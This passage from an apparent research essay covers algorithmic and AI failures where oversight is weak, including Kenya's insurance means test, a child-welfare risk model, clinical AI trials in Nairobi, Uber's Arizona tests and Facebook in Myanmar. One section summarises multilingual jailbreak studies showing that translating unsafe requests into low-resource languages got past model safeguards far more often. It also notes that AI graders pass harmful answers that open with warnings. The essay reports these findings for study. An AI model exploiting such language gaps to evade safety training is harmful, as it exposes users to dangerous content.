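Low payment rates are also weak evidence against the algorithm. Capital FM's *Only 1 in 6 SHA members actively contributing despite 32m registration* (2026) reports that about five million of the 32 million people registered were paying in July. The 32 million include children and other dependants, so the ratio makes payment look rarer than it is. But informal workers probably do pay rarely. In March there were 4.78 million active contributors and 4.2 million salaried members, whose employers deduct their contributions. Even if only three quarters of the salaried members were active, just 13% of informal members would be paying. Members of parliament blamed irregular and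 seasonal incomes, which would make regular payments difficult whatever the amount.

Still, Kenya's case probably counts as a serious incident, because the overcharging has persisted and can keep many people from getting care. The system is unreliable rather than misaligned, because it estimates incomes, as its designers intended, but gets them wrong for the poorest.

The government has kept enrolling people since then. In July 2026 President William Ruto said the government would drop a means-tested model for funding university students, and a senator urged him to scrap SHA for the same reasons (allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026)). Ruto kept SHA. On 16 November it began a month of home visits to register people and check their payments, according to allAfrica's *SHA Commences Door-to-Door Nationwide Registration and Compliance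 Drive* (2026). In late November the means test was still setting premiums for informal households.

### A child-welfare model with an impressive score

Kenyan families can compare their premium with what they earn, but parents have no similar way to judge a child's risk score, so they depend even more on somebody checking the model. Eticas checked one that scored 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. The model combined 280 variables from seven government sources, such as school and criminal records, and each month suggested an alert for the 5% of children with the highest scores.

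The model's headline score of 0.94 was its AUC, or area under the curve. This means that if one child was picked at random from those the authorities later separated from their families and another from those they did not, there was a 94% chance that the model had given the first child the higher score. The AUC measures how well the model ranks children, but not how many of its alerts are false.

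Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the authorities separate about 3 children in every 1,000 from their families, and that the model caught 73% of them at the threshold for alerts. For every 100,000 children, that gives:

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about one in 23 children with an alert is a true case, and the model misses 81 of the 300 true cases. It can do this badly with an AUC of 0.94 because true cases are so rare. On average, 6% of the other children score higher than a child who is later separated, which is nearly 6,000 children in every 100,000, or 20 times the number of true cases.

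Strictly, the AUC does not depend on how rare separations are, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that their rarity inflates it. Officials therefore cannot tell from the AUC that most alerts will be false.

A child with an alert is about 15 times as likely as the average child to be separated later, so a childhood office could reasonably use alerts to decide whom to visit first. But a caseworker who hears "94% accurate" may mistakenly assume that a child without an alert is safe, or that a family with one has probably done something wrong.

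### Predicting the wrong thing

The model's stated purpose was to find children whose rights were at risk. The developers tried five possible measures of this and chose separation from the family because the model could predict it best. Even perfect predictions of separation would therefore not necessarily have identified the children most in need.

But officials decide whether to separate a child, and many abused children are never separated because their cases don't reach the agency or a judge decides against it. If these children got no alert, they count as correct results in the table instead of among the 81 misses.

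A model trained on past decisions tends to flag families like those the agency already knows. Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and local incomes fell. Poverty may put children at risk, but officials may also intervene more readily in poor families, and the model can't separate these two effects.

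The records also left out some children, because many migrant children lack the national identity number that links government records. The model predicted high risk for citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children, although migrant children may well be in more danger. The developers had left out whether a child was indigenous, but the model still predicted higher risk for indigenous children, and without that variable officials could not easily monitor the difference.

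The system also scored children whose parents it had no information about, although the developers had excluded such children from training and testing, along with 16- and 17-year-olds. The 73% detection rate therefore does not show how well the model works for children without parental information, some of whom may be among the most vulnerable in the country.

Eticas could find all this because the international institution that had funded the model commissioned an audit and gave the auditors broad access to data. But nobody was obliged to release the findings or act on them.

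### When auditors cannot get in

Amnesty International did not get even that far in the Indian state of Telangana. The state's Samagra Vedika system uses entity resolution to work out which records in different databases belong to the same person. If officials use the results to decide who qualifies for welfare, a mistake can deny help to people who are eligible. For example, if the system attributes a car to a poor man because its owner has a similar name, his family will look too rich to qualify.

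Amnesty tried to audit the system but could not get access, so in 2024 it published its intended method and its human rights findings instead. To measure how often the system links the wrong people, an auditor would need to check a sample of its matches against the people concerned.

Telangana is open to some outside scrutiny. Developers of a system that maps the state's crops shared their work with Eticas for an assessment that Germany's development agency supported. Access may depend on who asks, because a funder can make it part of a project, while a campaign group has to persuade a government to expose its own decisions.

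Outsiders can sometimes audit an automated system without access to its inner workings. In Argentina, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed a system for predicting teenage pregnancies in Salta from its published method and found contaminated training data. The research group LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment programme and documented delays and rejections by caste. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the AI "black box" is largely a myth, because auditors mostly need to know what happened to people. This approach works well when each outcome leaves a record, as a payment does, but less well when a family never learns that it got no help because of a model.

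### Did rich countries find and fix their failures sooner?

| | Began | Public evidence of failure | Main source of that evidence | Ended | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | December 2016 | Recipients, charities, journalists | November 2019 | Refunds and compensation |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | 2015 | Claimants and their lawyers | August 2015 | Compensation for some |
| Dutch risk model | 2013 | By 2019 | Parents, lawyers, journalists | 2019 | At least €30,000 promised to each family |
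| Kenya's means test | October 2024 | May 2026 | Journalists | Still in use | Individual appeals |
| Latin American child-welfare model | By 2019 | 2026 | Auditors | Probably still in use | None known |

Kenya discovered its failure almost as quickly as Australia did. The press investigation appeared 19 months after launch, and Australian newspapers were reporting false debts 17 months after Robodebt began. Kenyans had complained on social media from early on. Kenya's Ombudsman also worked better than Australia's. It forced SHA to release information, while Australia's accepted a false explanation and cleared Robodebt.

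The child-welfare model is the clearest example of slow discovery, because the audit was not published for six years. Australian officials also hid legal advice, but journalists and claimants could see the false debts themselves.

In both groups of countries, the evidence came mainly from people outside the agency that used the system. Victims in the rich countries got more help afterwards, above all from Australia's Royal Commission. No inquiry with similar powers has examined Kenya's algorithm.

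It is too soon to conclude that Kenya is slower than Australia to fix its failure. Kenya's means test has run for 26 months, and Robodebt was still sending out false debts at that point in its 52-month run. Robodebt ended 35 months after newspapers exposed it. If Kenya's means test lasted as long after its own exposure, it would continue until April 2029.

One reason to expect a longer wait in Kenya is that the government published its formula as part of the rules for the new insurance scheme, so a premium can be far too high for a family and still be legal. Robodebt collapsed because averaged income could not prove a debt under existing law. Kenyans might have to challenge the rules themselves, perhaps on constitutional grounds. Dutch parents were in a similar position, and the courts upheld a harsh recovery rule against them for years.

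### What the known cases leave out

Somebody uncovered all of these failures, and looking only at uncovered failures makes countries with weak oversight seem quicker at finding them than they are. Suppose two countries each launched many faulty systems three years ago. A failure takes two years on average to discover in the first country and 20 in the second, and within each country the chance of discovery is the same every month. By now, people would know about 78% of the failures in the first country and 14% in the second. But the known failures would have taken an average of 1.1 years to find in the first country and 1.5 in the second, so the known cases alone would show almost none of the tenfold difference in discovery time.

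Kenya's 19 months could be typical of the country, or the case could be a rare success that needed three newsrooms, an Ombudsman's order and a leaked report. The rich-country cases are unusually famous, so they probably make remedies in rich countries look better than they usually are.

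## Do AI systems fail more often outside the places they were tested?

The earlier example with invented numbers assumed that AI systems fail twice as often in the place with weak oversight, because its cases suit them less well. Measurements suggest that systems often make more mistakes with people, languages and records unlike those in their developers' tests. The gap varies a lot, and newer models have narrowed it. A system that makes more mistakes in Nairobi than in New York could still do more good in Nairobi if clinicians there have less help.

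### Why accuracy drops

A model learns from past examples which facts tend to go together, such as low oxygen and death in hospital. Its predictions stay accurate only where the same links hold. If its training data include few young women, it has little basis for predicting outcomes for them. The Latin American child-welfare model scored teenagers whom its developers had left out of the data altogether.

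Equipment and records can also cause problems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Eticas advised the developers of a crop-mapping system in the Indian state of Telangana to make it handle poor field photographs better. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) reviewed an AI assistant at 16 Kenyan clinics. It made things up in 3.4% of visits, most often by misreading the clinicians' acronyms or drug names.

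Most of the child-welfare model's alerts were false because true cases were so rare. For the same reason, a larger share of a hospital model's alerts will be false if it is used where fewer patients deteriorate. Suppose a model raises an alert for 90% of patients who will deteriorate and 10% of those who won't. In a hospital where 20% of patients deteriorate, 1,000 patients produce 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% of alerts are correct. In a health centre where 2% deteriorate, the same number of patients produces 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 16% are correct.

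Researchers in India measured losses of this kind before chatbots became common. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three Indian audits of commercial face and speech recognition, dating from 2021 and 2022. All three adapted a method from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that compared error rates between groups of people instead of relying on one overall score. Services that did well on Western test data did much worse on Indian faces and voices. The speech audit also found that poor reference data can distort results, because an auditor with a faulty transcript will mark a correct answer as a mistake.

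### Accuracy in African languages

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks that includes reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. The tasks cover English and 14 African languages, such as Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the models.

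| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

The two Gemma models are successive open-weight models of the same size from Google. The gap fell by about ten points from the first to the second, while the English score hardly changed. The two commercial models have much smaller gaps, so a clinic that saves money by running a small open-weight model may get worse service in its own language.

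The gap also depends on the task. GPT-4.1 recognised what a user wanted almost as often in the African languages (84.4%) as in English (87.8%). In mathematics, it got 18% of answers wrong in English and 40% in the African languages, slightly more than the doubling in the invented example.

All four models are more than a year old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives average scores between 90.5% and 93.2% on three multilingual tests, so leading models have clearly improved. But a model with a high average can still do badly in some languages. On a test of 40 languages, a model could average 93% while scoring only 60% in two of them, if it averaged about 94.7% in the rest.

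Azime and colleagues suspect that a shortage of training text is part of the problem. African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text that excludes English, while Russian makes up 13%. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the shortage is worst for the smaller ones. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models handle common African languages such as Swahili and Yoruba well, but that their ability in others is patchy.

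Smaller developers can improve AI in local languages without waiting for the largest companies. Akera and colleagues, who work at Sunbird AI in Uganda, adapted a Chinese open-weight model to understand most Ugandan languages better than any other model available at the time. Adams and colleagues found that governments recognise the need for AI in local languages but don't require developers to provide it, so the larger developers face little government pressure.

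### Does safety training carry over?

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and to handle risky subjects carefully. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes how poorly this training once carried over to languages with little training data. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into such languages, and the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in these languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in well-covered ones. The 2024 finding matters more here because it held even when users had no bad intent.

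More recent tests have found smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 of its 375 replies (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. The counts rely on software to label the replies, and with only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be up to about 4%. The fall from 79% to 9% doesn't by itself show progress, because the model and requests differ from those of 2023.

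Government AI institutes, including Kenya's, ran a broader test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 74% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of request, so the choice of model could matter more than the language.

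AI models are sometimes less safe in English than in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 versions of commercial models in ten languages. Twenty-two versions were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Vij and colleagues also found weaker protection of private information in English than in several other languages.

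The safety gap between English and other major languages has almost disappeared in the newest models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it responded harmlessly to between 99.1% and 99.8% of forbidden requests in each of seven languages, and did slightly better in Hindi than in English. It refused 0.94% of harmless requests in Hindi, compared with 0.21% in English. But none of the seven languages has little training data, so these results are very little evidence of how the model behaves in languages that do, such as Wolof.

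A model that refuses the right requests may still respond differently depending on the user's language. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's analysis, Claude questioned assumptions and corrected details more in English and Russian, and was warmest in Hindi. If that carries over to medical questions, Claude may be less likely to correct a Hindi speaker who has misunderstood a dose.

Developers who test a model in many languages often use another AI model to grade the answers, because human reviewers are expensive. Vij and colleagues found that their AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15% of answers in Telugu and 19% in Japanese. It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. A developer could therefore believe a model is safe in a language where it isn't.

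### Robot Laura and younger women

Accuracy can also differ between patients on the same ward. The Brazilian system Robot Laura predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. It uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, taken over 24 hours. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics.

Eticas audited the model for the Inter-American Development Bank, using 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. The model was trained to predict deaths in hospital, and was designed to overpredict them so that it would miss fewer dying patients. It predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred. Among men, it predicted that 31% would die and 17% did; among women, it predicted 26% and 12% died.

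That caution produced a higher share of false alarms for young women than for young men. Among patients aged 18 to 39, an alert was correct 67.9% of the time for men and 39.3% of the time for women. A busy nurse could reasonably learn to see the men first, and the young women who really were in danger would then wait longer.

Robot Laura also missed young women in danger at 1.43 times the rate for the auditors' comparison group, so staff had less reason to relax when no alert appeared for a young woman. A lower death rate among young women could explain the extra false alarms but not the extra misses. The model is probably less accurate at assessing risk from their vital signs. Eticas recommended warning hospital staff about this and adjusting the model.

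The exact figures are less certain than they look. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't say how many young patients were in the sample. If only 30 young women had received alerts, chance alone could move the 39.3% by about 17 points either way. The measure also counts an alert as false if staff acted on it and saved the patient, so some of the gap could reflect successful treatment of young women, though that would not explain the missed cases.

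### An AI assistant in Nairobi

The best evidence that AI can help where health care is stretched comes from Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit, but the officer makes every decision. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

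*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda gave AI Consult, a decision support tool, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

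Those percentages, combined with the study's estimate that the tool prevents one treatment error per 13.9 visits, imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29%. The raters applied a demanding standard of care and often disagreed with each other, but by that standard, mistakes were very common with or without AI.

Penda achieved these results after extra work to get clinicians to act on the tool's warnings. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as the tool would have raised for clinicians without it. Penda then made the software faster, coached staff and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without the tool. During the first month, an infant with low oxygen died after AI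 Consult had recommended oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors rated written records, which the tool encouraged clinicians to make longer. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

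### Did patients get healthier?

A later trial measured patients' health more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

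Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated effect of AI was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Any benefit over two weeks was probably small. The tool did improve clinicians' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, and it reduced spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

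The trial may have hidden some of the tool's benefit because most patients recovered anyway, which left few treatment failures to prevent, and because clinicians fully followed the tool's advice in only about a fifth of the red warnings that experts reviewed. The tool may matter most in rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and says she would normally have sent the child home. AI Consult prompted her to refer the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

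Rare harms are just as hard to detect. Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to AI. But the AI group had about 4,700 patients, so AI could still seriously harm as many as one in 1,600. At that rate, there would be about 250 cases across Penda's 400,000 visits a year.

Outside reviewers also judged an earlier version less safe than Penda's staff did. The staff checked 100 cases from 2024 and found no unsafe advice. The doctors recruited by Agweyu and colleagues for their safety review found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%) from the same year. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no harmful recommendations about once in 3,000 tries, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

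### When is an imperfect AI better than none?

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* suggests that AI could narrow the gap between medical knowledge and the care a patient receives at a busy Kenyan clinic. On this argument, an AI system in Kenya should be compared with the patient's real alternative, which is an overworked clinician or no care at all, rather than with the same system in Boston.

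In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and had experts grade the answers to about 500 of them. All five language models tested scored higher than local doctors and nurses. The best, Gemini-2, scored 0.83 points higher than the doctors on a five-point scale. Four of the models scored an average of only 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, a much smaller gap than their lead over the clinicians. The fifth, an open medical model called Meditron, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda.

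Experts may have favoured the models' answers because they were longer, and a good written answer does not guarantee good treatment. A Nigerian study, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, also found that health workers gave better answers with ChatGPT's help, but it too measured the quality of answers rather than patients' recovery.

AI reduces total harm only if it improves on what people would otherwise get. Robodebt did not, because it replaced officials who had been checking each case. Staff must also accept good advice more often than bad. In the safety review of AI Consult, using the tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's notes in 118 visits, while 67 of its harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. That is a net gain if the two kinds of error are equally serious, but the gain would disappear if the harmful advice were on average 1.8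 times as dangerous as the risks removed.

Someone therefore has to measure both numbers locally. Penda can do so because it has electronic records, a quality team and a "shadow mode", in which the tool reviews visits without showing clinicians its warnings. Any clinic with digital records could test a system on its own patients this way before relying on it. But few health services could afford to have experts check every answer. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, expert checking would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its evaluators.

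Penda has strong internal checks in a country with weak national oversight, so its results can't show what happens at a clinic that installs a similar tool and never reviews it. Agweyu and colleagues expect that the benefit could be greater at clinics with fewer resources, because Penda's standard of care was already fairly high. Those clinics would also find it harder to notice bad advice. Deaths caused by AI are serious incidents even where AI prevents more deaths than it causes, so a country could have one of the first such incidents while its patients were better off overall.

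## Do companies take more risks where oversight is light?

Unlike Penda Health, some companies may respond to weak outside checks by spending less on their own. They could do this by moving a risky activity, such as testing an unfinished product, to a place with lenient rules, or by offering the same product in many countries but paying for proper checks in only some of them.

When companies move risk to a lenient place, they increase people's exposure there and bring in the newest and least tested technology early. When they neglect a market, a smaller share of failures is caught there, often in a product that people in rich countries have used for years. The first serious failures of a new technology should therefore happen in lenient places if companies mostly move risk. If they mostly neglect markets, the harm there may come later but be worse.

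### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. Uber argued that the rules did not cover its cars because a person had to monitor them constantly, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*. California revoked the registrations of the 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". Arizona treated self-driving cars like any others.

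Uber's move to Arizona is among the clearest examples of a company taking risk to where oversight is lighter, but most of its competitors did not follow. Etehad (2016), in *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*, reported that twenty companies, including Tesla and Google, were complying with California's rules. Uber got a California permit a few months later.

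On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She is widely regarded as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

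The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The system relied instead on the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

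Uber had also removed other protections. It switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) reported that Uber had planned to put two people in the front of each car in San Francisco. By the time of the crash, it was using one. A camera filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the footage. When Uber later simulated the crash, its September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian and braked in time.

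The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

California's permit might not have prevented the crash. It required trained operators who watched the road, but Uber had trained the operator in this crash, and California also allowed companies to test with a single operator. Pennsylvania, where Uber was also testing, had no guidance until July 2018, when it asked for either a second operator or extra training for a single operator on roads with limits above 25 mph. The limit on the road in Tempe was 45 mph. The NTSB pointed out that there was no comprehensive study of whether any state's rules made testing safer.

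Requiring a permit means that someone outside the company reads its plan. All six companies that applied in Pennsylvania had to supply more information before the state approved them. In Arizona, Uber did not have to explain to anyone why one operator was enough. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 the state still had no approval process, so another company could have tested cars in the same way.

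### Driverless cars under closer regulation

The industry stayed in California despite the state's strict rules, and by January 2019 California had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator. Serious accidents still happened there. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

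Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Prosecutors later announced that the company had accepted responsibility and would pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Cruise denied withholding anything from the state and said it had shared the full video (Axios, *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco*, 2023).

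Arizona acted faster against Uber than California did against Cruise. A state can react to a widely known death without an elaborate permit system. California and federal rules mattered more for the part of the Cruise accident that was easier to miss, because they required the company to describe it.

When Cruise resumed testing in 2024, with human safety drivers, it started in Phoenix, Arizona. This resembles Uber's move, but Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise said it chose Phoenix because of the number of its employees there and the city's support for driverless cars, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cruise Resumes Operations in Phoenix, AZ and Dallas, TX*. A company may be drawn to a friendly government even when a stricter one would allow the same activity.

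Regulators can also check whether a repair worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update in November 2025, and a year later the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

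These cases are too few to show whether self-driving cars are more dangerous in lenient states, and that comparison would also require the number of miles driven in each state. But one company moved its risky tests to Arizona after a dispute over rules, and the tests ended in an early self-driving car death. This gives some support to the expectation that serious harm comes first where oversight is weakest, although Arizona is a rich state in a rich country.

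### Facebook's neglect of Myanmar

Facebook offered much the same social network in Myanmar as elsewhere, rather than moving a dangerous experiment there, and its use grew very quickly. By 2018 an estimated 20 million of the country's 50 million people were on it, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Ranking software chose which posts people saw first, and moderators and other software were supposed to remove posts that broke the rules.

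Few of those moderators could read Burmese. A Reuters investigation in August 2018 found that in early 2015, only two people reviewing problem posts at Facebook spoke the language. By June 2018, a contractor in Malaysia had about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar, or roughly one for every 330,000 users. Germany had recently passed a law threatening social networks with fines of up to €50 million, and The New York Times reported in May 2018 that Facebook had more than 1,200 moderators there. With about 30 million German users, that was one for every 25,000, or 13 times as many per user as for Myanmar. The true gap may be smaller, because moderators in Germany may also have handled posts from other countries.

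Software could not make up for the shortage because it handled Burmese badly, an early and extreme case of the language gaps found in AI models. Reuters found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a Burmese post calling for the killing of Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow. Local groups did some of the checking without pay. In September 2017, chain messages warned Buddhists and Muslims that the other side was about to attack. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later credited the company's systems with detecting the messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they had reported the messages themselves, after the messages had already spread for days.

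By then the army had begun a campaign of killing and burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses. In August 2018 it reported that Facebook's response to hate speech had been "slow and ineffective", although it had recently improved, according to Stephanie Nebehay of Reuters. The investigators did not say how much of the violence Facebook had caused, but they called for an independent examination of that question. They also regretted that the company could not give them figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

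Facebook paid the consultancy BSR to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, but BSR kept editorial control of the report, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Warofka (2018) summarized the findings for Facebook in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* and agreed that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the network to incite violence. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that journalists had taken the assessment for an admission of guilt, perhaps partly because of Warofka's note, when the assessment itself gave a different picture.

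### How much did the ranking algorithm matter?

In its announcement, BSR attributed the problem to a minority of users who wanted to incite violence. On that view, Facebook failed by not removing their posts. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's algorithms had spread anti-Rohingya posts. Posts that make people angry attract comments and shares. If the software treats these as signs of interest, it will show the posts to more people, even though nobody at the company wants to promote hatred.

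There are good reasons to doubt that ranking was the main cause. The state had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and soldiers carried out the killings. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on a secret military propaganda operation on Facebook. The operation ran popular pages whose followers would have seen many of the posts however Facebook ranked them. Facebook's best-known change to favour posts that prompt conversation came in January 2018, after the worst of the violence, though its ranking already rewarded comments and shares.

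In the most direct test, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with the company during the 2020 US election to give some users a ranked feed and others a chronological one. The chronological feed contained less uncivil material but more material from untrustworthy sources, and using it for three months had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes. There is no equivalent experiment from Myanmar, and the American result may not apply in a country where many people knew the internet mainly through Facebook.

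So the ranking algorithm's share of the harm is unknown. The neglect is much better documented, because even Facebook agrees that it did too little. Myanmar also fits the prediction that neglect leads to later but worse harm. By 2017 Facebook had been running for more than a decade, and many of its faults had appeared first in richer countries, where far more people could notice and complain.

### The 737 MAX and dependence on a distant regulator

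A country can also suffer when it relies on a richer country's oversight and that oversight fails. Few governments have the resources to examine a new airliner independently, so most rely heavily on the regulator in the manufacturer's country. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

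In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to tip the nose up in some manoeuvres. The program relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and both times the reading was wrong. MCAS was simple automation, not AI, but an AI agent could fail in a similar way, by repeatedly acting on false information while the person in charge does not understand what it is doing.

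The pilots of the Lion Air flight had probably never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manuals. The agency also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As with Robodebt and Cruise, a capable overseer lacked facts that the organisation it was checking had.

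American airlines flew the same aircraft with the same omission in the manual, so Boeing did not treat only poor countries this way. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. When Lion Air considered simulator training, Boeing employees persuaded it that the training was unnecessary.

The location of the crashes is also weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 387 MAX aircraft in service by March 2019, only 74 belonged to US airlines. If every aircraft had been equally likely to crash, there would have been about a 65% chance of both crashes happening outside the United States (313/387 × 313/387).

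### Design, maintenance or pilots?

Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 report. Several concerned MCAS and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to it, and others concerned maintenance. A repair shop in Florida had calibrated the sensor wrongly, and Lion Air's engineers had no record of the post-installation test that should have revealed the error. The aircraft had the same fault on a flight the night before the crash. That crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, cut power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. But they did not report everything that happened, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

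The writer and pilot William Langewiesche argued in The New York Times Magazine in 2019 that better-trained crews could have handled both emergencies. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, disagreed. He had tried the failure in a simulator and argued that pilots should not have to compensate for such a design. Boeing had some warning of the problem. The US House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the fault in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

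Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, focused on MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but complained that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. The NTSB also thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault.

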